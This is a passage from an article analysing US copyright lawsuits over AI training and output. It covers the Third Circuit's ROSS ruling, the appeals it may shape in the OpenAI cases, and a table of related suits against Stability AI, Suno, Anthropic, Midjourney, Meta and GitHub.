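He could also rule differently on training and retrieval. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told him that training the models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely was not. That division is sensible because ROSS's search engine retrieved only judicial opinions, which nobody owns, so the Third Circuit never had to consider a product that retrieves the plaintiff's own articles.

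The timing of an appeal depends on who wins. If OpenAI wins on every claim in a suit, the plaintiffs can appeal immediately. If OpenAI loses on fair use, it would ordinarily have to wait until a court had decided damages, unless Stein and the Second Circuit allowed an early appeal like the one ROSS had. With billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI would have a strong reason to ask for one.

### Other cases that could reach the open questions

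Several other suits match specific questions left open by the ROSS ruling better than the OpenAI cases do. The stage of each case below is dated because such cases move, and often settle, quickly.

| Case and court | Works | Stage | Open point it could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Northern California | Photographs and captions | Refiled August 2025 | Whether an image generator shares a photo library's purpose |
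| *UMG Recordings v. Suno*, Massachusetts | Sound recordings | Warner settled November 2025, without Universal or Sony | Whether making new music is a different purpose from selling recordings |
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, Northern California | Song lyrics | Judge refused an early injunction March 2025 | Whether lost training licence fees count as harm |
| *Disney v. Midjourney*, Central California | Film and television characters | Filed June 2025 | How far recognizable copies in the output weaken a defence of the training |
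| *Kadrey v. Meta*, Northern California | Books | Meta won on training June 2025 | Whether market dilution counts as harm, if the authors appeal |

Getty's suit against Stability AI may be the generative AI case most similar to ROSS. Getty accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs. In 2023, Getty released an image generator trained on its own library, much as Thomson Reuters trained an AI search function on its headnotes. The competition is easy to see, since a customer who needs a picture of a lighthouse for a brochure can license one from Getty or generate one with Stability AI's model. Stability AI has a better argument than ROSS that its copying was necessary, because ROSS already had about ten million public judicial opinions and no free archive of photographs is as complete.

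The record labels' suit against Suno would test whether music generators and recordings serve the same purpose. Suno told the court in 2024 that its training data included essentially all the music files of reasonable quality on the open internet. That admission leaves little dispute about copying, so the main remaining question is fair use. An appeal would go to the First Circuit in Boston, adding a fourth appeals court that could rule on the issue.

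The circular argument over licence fees came up early in the lyrics case. The music publishers sought an injunction, arguing partly that Anthropic's copying was damaging the market for training licences. Judge Eumi Lee replied that they were asking her to define that market before anyone had settled whether developers needed licences at all. She ruled only on the injunction, so the publishers could raise the point again with sales figures.

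Midjourney and Runway, which both generate images and video, filed a brief supporting OpenAI in the New York case, Hendrix reports. Disney's complaint shows pictures of characters such as Darth Vader beside Midjourney's versions. Midjourney therefore can't argue, as ROSS could, that its customers saw nothing belonging to the plaintiff.

The Ninth Circuit will probably hear the first appeals from California, but it has had few opportunities to rule so far. Anthropic's settlement ended the authors' case against it. In the Meta case, Judge Chhabria left undecided a claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them, so the authors couldn't appeal immediately. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear *Doe v. GitHub*, which programmers brought over an AI coding assistant. The court must decide whether a developer breaks the law against removing copyright notices when the output isn't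 identical to the original code, so it could rule without addressing fair use.

### How judges and lawyers have used ROSS

Bibas's 2025 ruling had little visible effect on the first generative AI decisions. Judges Alsup and Chhabria did not have to follow it, and four months later both found that training language models on books was fair use. The Copyright Office discussed Bibas's ruling, then the only US decision on fair use and AI training, in its May 2025 report on generative AI training.

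The 2026 opinion carries more weight because it comes from an appeals court, and its best-documented use so far is the Copyright Alliance's October brief against OpenAI. Many of the groups on each side of the OpenAI case had already taken sides in the ROSS appeal. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Authors Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among ROSS's supporters, and the record industry's and book publishers' trade associations among Thomson Reuters's. A month after the ruling, all of them were filing in New York, with ROSS's supporters backing OpenAI and Thomson Reuters's supporters opposing it.

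The groups that supported ROSS haven't softened their position. One of them, the computer industry association, told Stein that training a generative model is "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate", in a passage Rijo quotes. The Third Circuit called ROSS's training minimally transformative at best. The association can reconcile its claim with that ruling by distinguishing generative from non-generative AI, but ROSS's own lawyer played down that distinction.
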